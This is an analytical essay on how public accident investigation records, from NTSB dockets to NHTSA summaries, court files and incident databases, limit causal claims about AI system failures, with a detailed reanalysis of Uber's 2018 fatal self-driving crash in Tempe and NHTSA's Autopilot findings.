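# What public accident investigation records can and cannot reveal about AI system failures

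## What accident records contain, who writes them, and what a causal claim requires

Accident investigation records are documents that investigators, regulators, companies and courts produce after a technology has hurt someone or nearly done so. Such records have existed in aviation for decades. They now exist for artificial intelligence (AI) too, in the form of crash reports on cars that steer themselves, reports of harm from medical devices that use machine learning, and accounts that AI developers publish when their own models misbehave.

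Most people who want to explain AI system failures, including researchers, journalists and legislators, had no part in investigating them and work from the public record. This record is everything an outsider can read about an accident: reports and their supporting files, database entries, court exhibits and company statements. A new causal analysis built from that material is a secondary reanalysis. The people who wrote the material had other aims. A safety investigator wants to prevent the next crash, a regulator has to decide whether to seek a recall, and a company's lawyers have to consider a lawsuit. The internal evidence (system logs, source code, configuration, model weights, training data, internal messages) mostly stays with the developer or operator. How much of the cause a reader can recover depends heavily on who wrote the record and what that person had the power to see.

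### Who writes the records

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and has no regulatory authority. Its final report gives a probable cause, which is the agency's formal statement of why the accident happened. It also publishes a docket of factual reports, interviews and data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), NTSB investigations have "no adverse parties" and do not determine liability or blame. Investigators have broad powers to subpoena testimony and evidence, enter property, and copy any record or correspondence they need for the investigation, regardless of date. The docket on Uber's 2018 fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an example of how much an investigation can make public. But the NTSB investigates only "selected" highway accidents. The NTSB's *The Party System* gives the agency's yearly caseload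 as about 2,000 aviation events and about 500 road, rail, marine and pipeline events combined, for a staff of about 400.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and investigates a narrower question, whether a product has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. *Open for Business*, a survey of the agency's work by the law firm Sidley, says that a case usually opens as a preliminary evaluation, often after complaints from owners. It may then move to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the evaluation and 18 for the analysis. By NHTSA's own count, its defects office has more than 90 staff to cover all vehicles on American roads, and it opened 28 investigations between mid-March and the end of November 2025. A 2023 government audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established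 and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety*, faulted how the office applies its risk-based method for analysing defects. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that an NHTSA investigation can end in a recall, while NTSB recommendations are not binding. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, still regards NTSB reports as the better guide to what an industry should change.

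NHTSA also receives crash reports that manufacturers must file under a 2021 federal order. The reports cover automated driving systems, which do all of the driving within set conditions, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human must supervise. Because manufacturers fill in the reports, NHTSA's database starts with their accounts of the crashes. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA questioned the carmaker Tesla about crash reports that arrived months late.

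A company sometimes commissions its own report, choosing the law firm or engineering consultants, setting the scope and deciding what to release, as the robotaxi operator Cruise did after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A company that has joined an NTSB investigation of the same accident must tell the agency about any such internal review and give it the findings. The company can mark parts as legally privileged, and the NTSB then decides whether it needs to make them public for the investigation.

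Court files can be more detailed than any of these, because a plaintiff can demand internal documents before trial. They are also the most openly partisan, since each side files what helps it win. Judges seal some of what is filed, and a settlement can end the case before much becomes public.

Volunteers, nonprofits and international bodies compile incident databases, largely from news stories. Their editors cannot compel anyone to provide information. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sorts reporting schemes into mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and finds each inadequate alone. It cites evidence from health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

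### The manufacturer as a party to the investigation

Because it has so few staff, the NTSB relies on outside experts. Under its party system, it can designate a manufacturer or operator as a party to the investigation if that organisation's products or employees were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical people. An NTSB investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each with an NTSB group chairman and engineers from the parties. Group members sign the field notes and write down any objections they cannot resolve. The chairman then drafts a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy before it goes into the docket. NTSB staff do the analysis without the parties, though each party may submit its own proposed findings and probable cause, which also go into the docket.

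Under the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which participants sign, a party may not withhold relevant information from the NTSB. It also may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants, or comment publicly on the cause until the Board has adopted its report.

The NTSB revoked Tesla's party status over this last point after a fatal Model X crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Tesla had issued a press statement about the accident. In a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the NTSB (2018) called the statement incomplete and analytical and objected that it speculated about the cause. Tesla said it had withdrawn. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the company withdrew because it knew it was about to be removed, and that leaving left it free to keep sharing information that could influence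 the public. A reader of the Mountain View record therefore has two early accounts, one of which the manufacturer wrote while investigators were still gathering facts.

A party that helps to write the facts by which others will judge it has a conflict of interest. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review of NTSB aviation investigations for the research organisation RAND, concluded that the system works well in most circumstances despite such inherent conflicts. Investigators probably depend more on the parties when a case involves learned driving software than when it involves aircraft. An outside laboratory can take apart a hydraulic pump, but investigators may be able to make little sense of a proprietary log without the engineers who designed it.

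US law also separates the NTSB's reasoning from its facts when an accident reaches court. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of a Board report may serve as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, this bar covers the report containing the Board's determinations, including probable cause, but not the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. Courts enforce the bar. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck both an NTSB report and the passages of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

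The rule lets the Board name a cause without deciding who pays. Because a jury can see the factual reports but not the analysis, a party has more reason to care about the wording of the facts than about the Board's conclusion, and this matters to anyone rereading the record. The jury never sees the Board's probable cause, so hired experts develop a separate account of the cause for the trial. That account may differ from the Board's even if neither side has made a mistake.

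### What investigators see and what they publish

Investigators can see some information that readers of the public record cannot. The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to give the public copies of what it receives, on request, but the Board may disclose trade secrets only to other federal agencies, to committees of Congress, to a court that will keep them confidential, or to the public where health and safety require it. A 2024 amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, extended this protection from trade secrets to confidential information more generally. The same law gave the NTSB until May 2026 to put every public docket online, regardless of age.

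The company marks each page it considers confidential. If the NTSB wants to publish a marked page, it must let the company comment and give it at least ten days' notice. It may publish the page when doing so is necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or the probable cause. This test is sensible for the agency but makes reanalysis harder, because confidential data can be released to support the Board's explanation, while data that would have supported a different one have no comparable route into the docket.

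The eCFR's *Confidential Business Information* sets out NHTSA's own confidentiality rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the agency's chief counsel could keep material confidential if it was a trade secret, or if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for NHTSA to obtain information in future.

In its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, NHTSA gathered much more than it published. It demanded production and field data, engineering details of how the system keeps drivers engaged, and Tesla's methods for developing and validating changes. It also held technical meetings with the company about particular crashes. When the case closed, the agency published *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of a few pages with crash counts by category and its conclusions.

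### Selection, legal caution and framing

Three processes shape what such documents can reveal, and they act at different points.

Selection is the process by which some events get noticed, reported and investigated while others leave no record. It begins with detection, and even a company monitoring its own system misses many incidents until a person reports them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Definitions also affect what gets recorded. According to the same paper, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the European Union's AI Act count an incident only once harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near misses. Investigators then have discretion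 over how fully to respond. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reproduces an NTSB manual for regional aviation investigators that lists press coverage and a celebrity on board among the factors to consider, although officials told the center's reporters that they prioritize events likely to yield industry-wide recommendations.

News reports of a crash can omit that software was in use. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, from Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla, matched federal crash reports to local coverage. In one case, a motorcyclist's death in Moraine, Ohio, every outlet had described the other vehicle as "a sedan", but the federal entry was for a Tesla with driver assistance on. Anyone building a database of AI incidents from that coverage would have had no reason to include the crash.

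Legal caution means omitting, redacting or carefully wording information because of liability, trade secrecy, privilege or regulatory exposure. It affects what people write down as well as what they release. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) tries to explain why companies have not contributed to the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded. Plaintiffs can obtain a written catalogue of harms, so the organisations best able to explain AI failures have the most reason not to document them. Many instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which avoid the vocabulary of harm. McGregor advises in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This may well make products safer, but it would also leave outsiders with less to read, because the company would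 keep the requirement and might not keep the account of what went wrong.

A reader usually cannot tell whether a blank in a record hides a damaging fact, a real trade secret, or nothing of interest.

Framing is the investigator's choice of questions, scope and stopping point, and it limits the causes an investigation can find. Lebow and colleagues urged the NTSB in 2000 to adopt a more expansive statement of causation. NHTSA's Autopilot summary provides an example of framing. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It excluded 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because the evidence was inconclusive, and 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no bearing on the crash. In the largest remaining group, 211 crashes, the car hit something in front of it. According to NHTSA, the severe cases arose when Autopilot encountered a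 situation it could not detect or respond to and the driver was not paying attention.

An investigator could stop there and name the driver as the cause. NHTSA also asked why so many drivers had stopped paying attention, and found that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep them engaged. Another investigator might have asked why the system failed to detect a vehicle in its path, but the published summary does not address that question. All three explanations fit the same crashes, and NHTSA published the one that answered the question it had chosen to ask as a defect regulator.

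### Five causal questions

"What caused the crash?" bundles together several questions that need different evidence. For an outsider they run roughly from easy to hard:

1. What happened?
2. Which component did what?
3. What change would have prevented it?
4. Why did the makers build or train the system that way?
5. How often do such failures occur?

Public records are strongest on the sequence of events. Video, skid marks, witness statements and the car's event data recorder can establish who was where, when and at what speed, and a good docket often contains all of this evidence. Thinner sources establish the sequence less reliably. For 510 of the 956 Autopilot crashes it reviewed, NHTSA relied mainly on narratives that Tesla had written. It obtained video and logs for only some of them, and for the rest it rated its confidence by the source material that Tesla listed.

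Determining what each component did in an accident requires time-stamped logs of its output, the software version, and someone who can read the log format. A driving system has separate software for detecting objects, predicting their movement, and planning a path, and often a monitor that watches the driver. From outside, a car that failed to detect a truck looks the same as one that detected it but planned its path badly.

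A claim that an accident "would not have happened if" one factor had been different is counterfactual. Some of these claims can be tested with arithmetic alone. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of them it was five seconds or more. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour, about 31 metres per second, covers about 156 metres in five seconds. If the obstacle is stationary, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, stops in about 117 metres. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided the crash, and establishing this requires no access to Tesla's code. With two seconds' warning, the distance is only 63 metres, and the same driver can reduce the speed of impact but not avoid it.

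No such calculation exists for the claim that a car with a better-trained detector would have braked. An outsider cannot work out by hand what learned software will do, and a small change in the input can alter the output in ways its own engineers did not expect. The direct test is to rerun the same system on the recorded situation with one factor changed. That requires the exact software version and the recorded sensor data, and companies seldom release either.

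Investigators who ask why the makers built a system as they did must examine the organisation as well as the machine. Sidhu and colleagues list records that would help, including design changes after release, documented safeguards, registers of assumed risks and the chain of approvals. For a learned system, the training data and the test results that the team saw before release would also help. The NTSB can subpoena these records and a litigant can demand them, but a reader of a finished report sees only what those processes made public.

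Estimating how often a system fails requires a complete count of failures and a measure of exposure, the amount of use (such as miles driven) needed to turn that count into a rate. Even the manufacturer can have poor data on both. NHTSA found that Tesla's remote data covered mainly crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes police report. It also found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla's remote reporting had missed. Frequency is the hardest question for outsiders, but a company with full logs might find it easier to answer than why its engineers made a choice six years ago.

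### How a file of crashes misleads: an invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver assistance system makes 1,000 perception errors, each of which will end in a crash unless the operator steps in. Operators are attentive during 950 of the errors and catch 99% of those. They are inattentive during the other 50 and catch 10% of those.

| | Operator attentive | Operator inattentive | Total |
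|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors the operator catches | 940.5 | 5 | 945.5 |
| Crashes | 9.5 | 45 | 54.5 |
| Share of crashes | 17% | 83% | 100% |

About 54 crashes follow, and about 83% of them involve an inattentive operator, although 95% of the errors occurred under an attentive one. Attentive operators throughout would have reduced the crashes to about 10, and software that made no errors would have prevented them all. An analyst with only the crash file is likely to call this an operator problem, which is partly right, but cannot compare the two remedies because the file leaves out the 945 errors that operators caught.

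The percentage is also blind to the quality of the software. Written out, the inattentive share of crashes is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.045 / 0.0545 ≈ 0.83

and the number of errors appears nowhere in it. A version that made 100 errors over the same distance would produce five or six crashes, a version that made 10,000 would produce about 545, and in both files 83% of the operators would be inattentive. The crash counts would differ, but without exposure the analyst could not tell worse software from a larger fleet.

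Better supervision lowers the share of crashes that involve inattention less than one might expect. If operators were inattentive during only 10 of the 1,000 errors, crashes would fall to about 19, but nearly half of those would still involve someone who was not watching. Crashes under human supervision over-represent failed supervision almost by definition, because supervision is meant to prevent crashes.

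In 82% of the 135 Autopilot incidents where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The agency treated the pattern of avoidable frontal crashes as grounds for finding a defect. Taken alone, the pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because some version of it would also occur with a well-designed system. NHTSA got better evidence from outside the crash records by testing vehicles and comparing Tesla with other manufacturers. It found that Tesla was an outlier that combined weak driver engagement with permissive operating limits. Autopilot's steering also resisted a driver's corrections and then switched off, whereas the other systems in the agency's tests paused and resumed. All of this evidence concerns the supervision of the software, and NHTSA published no figure for how often an alert driver corrected an error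 in Autopilot's perception.

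## Uber's 2018 fatal crash in Tempe: a detailed public docket and its reanalysis

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, and one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise it. Outsiders rarely get a fuller record than the one the NTSB published on this crash, so it is a fair test of how much a careful reader can learn when access is good.

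### From detection to impact

Most of the reconstruction appears in two NTSB documents: the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a factual report from the docket, *Vehicle Automation Report*. Under the NTSB's party system, Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the group that produced the automation report. The data came from Uber, which gave investigators a summary of events before the crash and, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings.

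Uber's software detected objects with lidar (which measures distance by laser), radar and cameras, then classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its previously detected locations, and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

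Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. Herzberg's classification changed many times.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
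| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right throughout. Her successive positions would have shown this sideways movement, but the system discarded them each time it changed her label. Even when a label lasted for a moment, the goal attached to it led to a wrong prediction, because vehicles and bicycles normally travel along a lane and she was walking across one. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an object partly in the car's lane, classified it as stationary and planned to pass it on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, the plan no longer worked, and the system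 detected an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a rate engineers call jerk). When the system recognised one, it suppressed its own response for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms from the software could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

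After the one-second delay, the car could brake hard only if braking within those limits would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The same limits defined an emergency, so the car could brake hard in an emergency only if the danger had eased during the second in which it did nothing. The NTSB does not spell out this consequence.

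The danger had not eased when the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had lost some speed before Vasquez took the wheel because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of Herzberg.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

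That result needs some caution because Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated brakes came on. But when the British testing firm Thatcham Research staged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB's conclusion that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash seems about right.

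### Why the software never saw a pedestrian

The NTSB gives two different reasons for the misclassification. In its factual account, the NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the system was not designed to account for jaywalkers. In its analysis, the agency says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and that it failed to identify Herzberg as one because identifying objects is hard for any such system.

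If the software classified people as pedestrians only near crosswalks, its designers had left out a foreseeable case, and it would have misclassified every jaywalker. If it instead failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night, the weakness was in its learned perception, and it might have recognised most other jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gave only the crosswalk explanation.

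The recognition explanation fits the technical description better. According to both NTSB documents, the software could use observed movement to predict the path of a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. That condition would make no sense if the software could not classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians. But this is an inference from the wording of a summary, and the classifier's output would settle the question.

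### What an attentive driver could have done

The evidence about the operator is much better, because readers can check her account against recorded data. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was attending to the tablet operators used to log events. The tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and records from a streaming service showed her account playing a television programme throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds to one second before impact.

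The car's forward-facing video misleads in the other direction, making the crash look almost unavoidable because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. A police officer who drove the same car slowly towards the site could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away.

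The NTSB calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, as Herzberg entered the lane beside it. The Board concluded that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact. If so, the limit is too short, because a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. At 44 mph, with the 0.92 g braking that police considered achievable on that road, the Volvo would have stopped in about 70 feet. The driver could therefore have traveled another 173 feet, for roughly 2.6 seconds, before having to brake.

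The correction supports the Board's finding that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Anyone can check the calculation because the Board published the speeds, distances and braking rate it used.

### The probable cause and the prosecution

The stated probable cause was Vasquez's failure "to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors listed first were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate means to address their complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

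By contrast, eleven of the 19 findings concern Uber's system or its management, and two concern what Vasquez did. Three of the eleven are favorable findings about changes Uber made after the crash. The Board found that Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, which increased the demands on the remaining operator. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

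All six recommendations went to Uber, regulators, Arizona and a body representing state vehicle administrators.

So a reader who stops at the probable cause learns mainly that an operator was watching her phone. The statement does not mention the changing classifications, the discarded history, the one-second delay or the disabled Volvo brakes, except insofar as the phrase "risk assessment procedures" covers them. Its wording also presents Vasquez as a person who failed, but Uber's part as a list of deficient procedures, without naming anyone who chose them.

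The same findings would have supported a statement that began with Uber's decision to rely on a single, unmonitored operator while testing software that could not anticipate jaywalkers, and listed the operator's distraction as a contributing factor. Either an attentive operator or software that predicted Herzberg's path would probably have prevented the death, and physical evidence cannot show which factor should come first. The Board ranked them by its convention of starting with the person who had the final chance to intervene.

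Who seems responsible also depends on how one describes the distraction. The NTSB calls it "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency of people who monitor a reliable machine to stop paying attention. By that description, Uber should have expected it. But the Board also calls Vasquez's longest glance, 26.5 seconds on the first lap of the route, a clear example of deliberate engagement in distraction, which sounds more like misconduct. In a concurring statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also attributed complacency to Uber's managers, for removing the second operator when testing seemed to be going smoothly.

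Prosecutors ultimately charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from Maricopa County, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The Board adopted its report eight months later, so its wording of the probable cause cannot have influenced that decision. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

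Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, which removed the likeliest occasion for its internal documents to come out in court.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car and Volvo's emergency braking left on. In 2020 it announced that it would sell its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLive's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

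### Macrae's reanalysis

The most ambitious reanalysis of this record is by Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at Nottingham University Business School. His paper *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Risk Analysis, 2022) draws on 48 public documents. Eighteen came from the NTSB, which had put 43 items in the docket in addition to its final report. Seven came from Uber, including an internal safety review and an external one that Uber had commissioned. The other 23 were press reports.

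Macrae used constant comparative analysis, a method from qualitative social science. The analyst goes through each document and labels every relevant passage, then compares the labels and merges them into a smaller number of broader concepts, and returns to the documents until the concepts account for everything in them. Macrae then compared the result with existing theories of accidents. It has 24 patterns of failure in five groups:

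- structural: how failures spread between parts of the system
- organisational: supervision, expertise and regulation
- technological: what the machine could and could not do
- epistemic: what people knew about how the system behaved
- cultural: the values and pressures that shaped decisions

The evidence supports some of the patterns much more firmly than others. One of the technological patterns is "hazard masking", in which a design feature hides a danger from the system itself. Macrae's main example is the rule that discarded an object's tracking history when its classification changed. The two NTSB documents he cites support this claim. Both describe the rule, give a timeline in which it operates repeatedly, and record that Uber later removed it. Macrae's label adds an interpretation, but a reader who trusts that Uber supplied accurate data can verify the mechanism without having to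 trust anyone's motives.

One of the cultural patterns, "existential pressure", has weaker support. This is the claim that people at Uber took on overambitious targets because they feared for the organisation's survival. Uber's chief executive at the time said on the record, in a 2016 interview, that if Uber were not among the first to market with self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". But the link to the crash comes from journalists' sources. In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on insiders, who put some of the blame on the car and its designers. Macrae cites it for the claims that managers issued new measures of passenger comfort in November 2017, allowing at most one "bad experience" per ride, and that a few days later engineers removed the car's ability to brake in an emergency.

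That would be an important fact about why the car did not brake, but the NTSB reports only Uber's own explanation for the one-second delay, which was false alarms, and doesn't say when the delay was introduced. Both accounts could be true, since braking for false alarms is uncomfortable as well as dangerous, but they lead to different conclusions about the company. Design records and internal messages from November 2017 could show which concern drove the decision. Interviews conducted a year later with people who had reason to distance themselves from the decision can, at best, only suggest an answer.

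Another cultural pattern, "concern quashing", has the same difficulty. The evidence for it comes partly from a second Business Insider article, from December 2018, which drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. They described a paranoid workplace, but in a leaked survey reported in the same article, staff said they felt good about the safety of their cars by then.

Macrae mostly marks such material with "reportedly", but goes further than the official source in two places. Macrae treats it as established that Volvo's brakes "would likely have prevented a fatal collision", where the NTSB wrote "might have". The simulation gives some support to the stronger wording, since even the three collisions it predicted were slow, but only if its ideal sensors are realistic. Macrae also writes that the one-second delay applied to "any perceived hazard", whereas Uber's rule applied only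 to emergencies as Uber defined them. Later readers who cite the reanalysis instead of the docket will repeat this error.

A single case coded by one author can show that a pattern occurred at least once, which is useful when a technology is new and few failures have a detailed record. It cannot show how common the pattern is, or whether it was decisive in this crash. Uber's rivals were also racing to market and relying on human supervisors, so without a look inside a company that had no fatal crash, we cannot tell whether existential pressure separates dangerous programmes from safe ones. Macrae describes no second coder, and another reader of the same 48 documents might not have arrived at the same five groups. A comparison of several analysis methods on this crash addresses that doubt more directly. Macrae also deliberately coded with existing accident theories in mind, which makes it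 less surprising that the results resemble them.

Macrae calls the framework "necessarily provisional", an early stage of theorising. It is useful as a list of things to look for in the next investigation, but its account of what caused Herzberg's death is only as reliable as the source behind each pattern.

### What even this docket leaves out

Neither the final report nor the automation report describes the data Uber used to train its perception software, so a reader cannot find out how many examples it contained of people pushing bicycles, or how many of those people were out at night and away from a crosswalk. The timeline gives one label at each moment and no confidence score, so a reader also cannot tell how close the software came to choosing "pedestrian" at any point. Both reports identify the software version, 2018.071.3p1, but include none of its code, and both state that path prediction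 depended on many factors not in the timeline.

They give a little more information about how often such errors happened harmlessly, but not enough to calculate a rate. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in two. These figures don't show how many jaywalkers the software misclassified but the car did not hit, because they were a few feet further along or an operator braked. Even the number of encounters is unclear. In its factual section, the NTSB wrote that operators met jaywalkers "routinely", but in its analysis it wrote "occasionally".

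Press reports suggest more incidents than the NTSB counted. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email in which Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, warned senior colleagues about frequent accidents. Miller sent it days before Herzberg's death, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Macrae cites reporting that a test vehicle was damaged almost every other day in the month before the crash. That would be about 15 times a month, while the NTSB's count averages about two. The counts may differ in what they include, such as scrapes during manual driving. Uber's incident database would resolve the discrepancy.

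The records of operators' phone use have the same gap. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But it recorded a video check only when the check found an infraction, so the records don't show whether those 18 came from 20 checks or 2,000, or whether Vasquez was typical of Uber's operators.

### Testing one counterfactual: no one-second delay

The delay looks like the most damning feature of the design, and the published figures allow a rough test of whether Herzberg would have lived without it. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and, based on its logged speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact.

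If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier. It still would not have braked hard, because avoiding the collision already required more braking than the limits allowed, and the car was not permitted to brake hard just to reduce the harm. Vasquez would have had 1.2 seconds' warning, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would not have braked before the impact. The change would therefore have made very little difference, unless the "gradual" slowdown was much sharper than the word suggests.

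To make a real difference, Uber would also have had to let the car brake to soften an impact. The estimates below assume that Uber allowed this and that braking increased from the mild slowdown already under way to the maximum of 7 metres per second squared.

| Rules in force 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Uber's actual rules | 39 mph |
| No delay, hard braking allowed, original limit on build-up | about 30 mph |
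| No delay, hard braking allowed, limit on build-up four times higher (as Uber set it after the crash) | about 22 mph |

Accounts of the crash give little attention to the limit on how fast braking could build up, but it matters a great deal. At the original setting, the car would have needed more than a second to reach full permitted braking. Pedestrians survive a 22 mph impact far more often than one at 39 mph, so Herzberg might have lived under the most favourable of these rules. The car might even have missed her. Macrae cites a press account of a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear, which takes about 0.4 seconds at a brisk pace. The hardest braking in the table would have delayed the car by about 0.3 seconds, and with a margin that small, hand arithmetic is not accurate enough to determine whether the car would have missed her.

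At this stage, even instant braking at 0.92 g would have stopped the car with less than two metres to spare. There was a better chance to avoid the collision in the preceding four seconds, when the sensors had detected Herzberg but the software repeatedly misclassified her and mispredicted her path. Stopping-distance calculations cannot show what the software would have predicted if it had kept her tracking history.

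At the NTSB's prompting, Uber reran the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the impact, which avoided the collision. But this version retained objects' tracking history, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer had the one-second delay, and the NTSB's automation report mentions "other changes" without listing them. The result suggests that the software Uber had six months later could have prevented the crash, but it cannot show which change was responsible or why the old version failed to recognise a pedestrian. Allowing for jaywalkers might explain the improvement if the old software recognised pedestrians only near crosswalks, but one of the unlisted changes is the more probable explanation if its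 perception was weak.

A more informative rerun would start from the software version in the car that night and change only the rule on tracking history. If the car then braked in time, changing that rule alone would have been enough. If it did not, the next run could also have the software assign Herzberg the goal of crossing the road. Further runs could vary her speed and angle slightly, as Volvo did, to check that the result did not depend on exact timing. The recording would be usable only until the car behaved differently from the original. After that, the engineers would need a simulator, because the sensors would have had a different view of the road.

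## Tesla crashes in Key Largo and Katy: vehicle logs that changed the first account

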